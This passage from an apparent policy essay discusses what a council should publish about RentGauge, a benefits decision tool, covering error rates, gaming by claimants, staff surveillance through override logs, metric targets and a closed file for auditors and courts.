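A more awkward problem is that publishing the record could damage the agency's reputation. Larkford would be publishing that 7% of its stopped payments were wrong, while a neighbouring council that never checked would have nothing embarrassing to publish. A police interviewee similarly said of accuracy figures that "60% doesn't sound very good at all". Requiring every council to publish the same checks would reduce the advantage of not checking. Councils should also publish the error rate from before they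 had the tool, if they know it.

The risk of gaming depends on the tool. One interviewee thought that criminals could exploit a tool that predicts which crimes the police can solve, because it uses only a few pieces of evidence. The same person did not expect this with domestic abuse, where emotions often run too high. In the RentGauge entry, the riskiest disclosure is that no officer looks at most claims. That might encourage dishonest claimants, though the random checks should deter them somewhat. The council should still withhold the exact difference in income that triggers a recommendation.

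Surveillance of staff is a more serious objection. In Chappidi and colleagues' study, 47% of participants said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one described an "Orwellian feeling". An officer who knows that a manager counts overrides may stop making them, as some call screeners in Allegheny County did. Larkford should therefore publish yearly totals for the whole team. With only seven officers, a monthly figure could reveal who rejected the most recommendations.

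Managers sometimes need to check individual officers' work. If one officer approves every recommendation within ten seconds, claimants would want somebody to notice. A fair rule might let managers use the log to choose which case files to read, but not to discipline anyone because of an override rate alone. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations adopt policies limiting the use of such records for monitoring workers.

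Any of the published figures could become a target. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of "coffee badging", where employees required to attend the office tap in with their card and leave soon afterwards. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours. If Larkford required officers to spend 12 minutes on each case, some would leave the file open while they did something else. If it wanted 12% of recommendations overridden, officers could reject a few that made little difference to anyone. The random rechecks are harder to manipulate if a separate team chooses the cases and officers do not know in advance which ones.

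### A file for auditors and courts

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish but essential to an investigation. Police interviewees suggested a non-public version of the British record, with independent oversight, for tools whose existence they would not normally confirm. A benefits agency has less need to keep the tool itself secret, but its case files contain personal data.

| Evidence | Public entry | File for auditors and courts |
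|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Yearly totals | Every decision and change, with times and a code for each officer |
| Screen | A made-up case | What the officer saw in each real case |
| Rules | A plain description | The exact thresholds in each version of the software |
| Error checks | How many cases the team rechecked, and how many were wrong | The rechecked files and the reasons for each error |
| Training | Its length and the average test result | The materials and the errors that officers missed |

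The fuller file would have helped the man who lost his housing benefit, because a court or tribunal could have seen the one line on the official's screen. It also protects better against false reporting, since an auditor can recalculate the public figures from the individual decisions. The agency would have to keep the file at least until the appeal deadline had passed and the next audit was complete, then delete personal data it no longer needed.

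But a closed file is useful only if someone reads it. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) warns that the courts of auditors, ombudsmen and media that help elected representatives oversee government AI have limited capacity and expertise. An overworked auditor may not look at RentGauge for years, and in the meantime the woman whose benefit stopped cannot inspect the file herself. Journalists and advice charities can use the public entry straight away, and may notice something that persuades the auditor to look.

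An agency might also move everything embarrassing into the closed file. The law could make this harder by requiring the agency to publish certain figures, including the override rate and the results of error checks. The public entry should also list what the closed file contains, why each item is withheld, and when someone outside the agency last examined the file.
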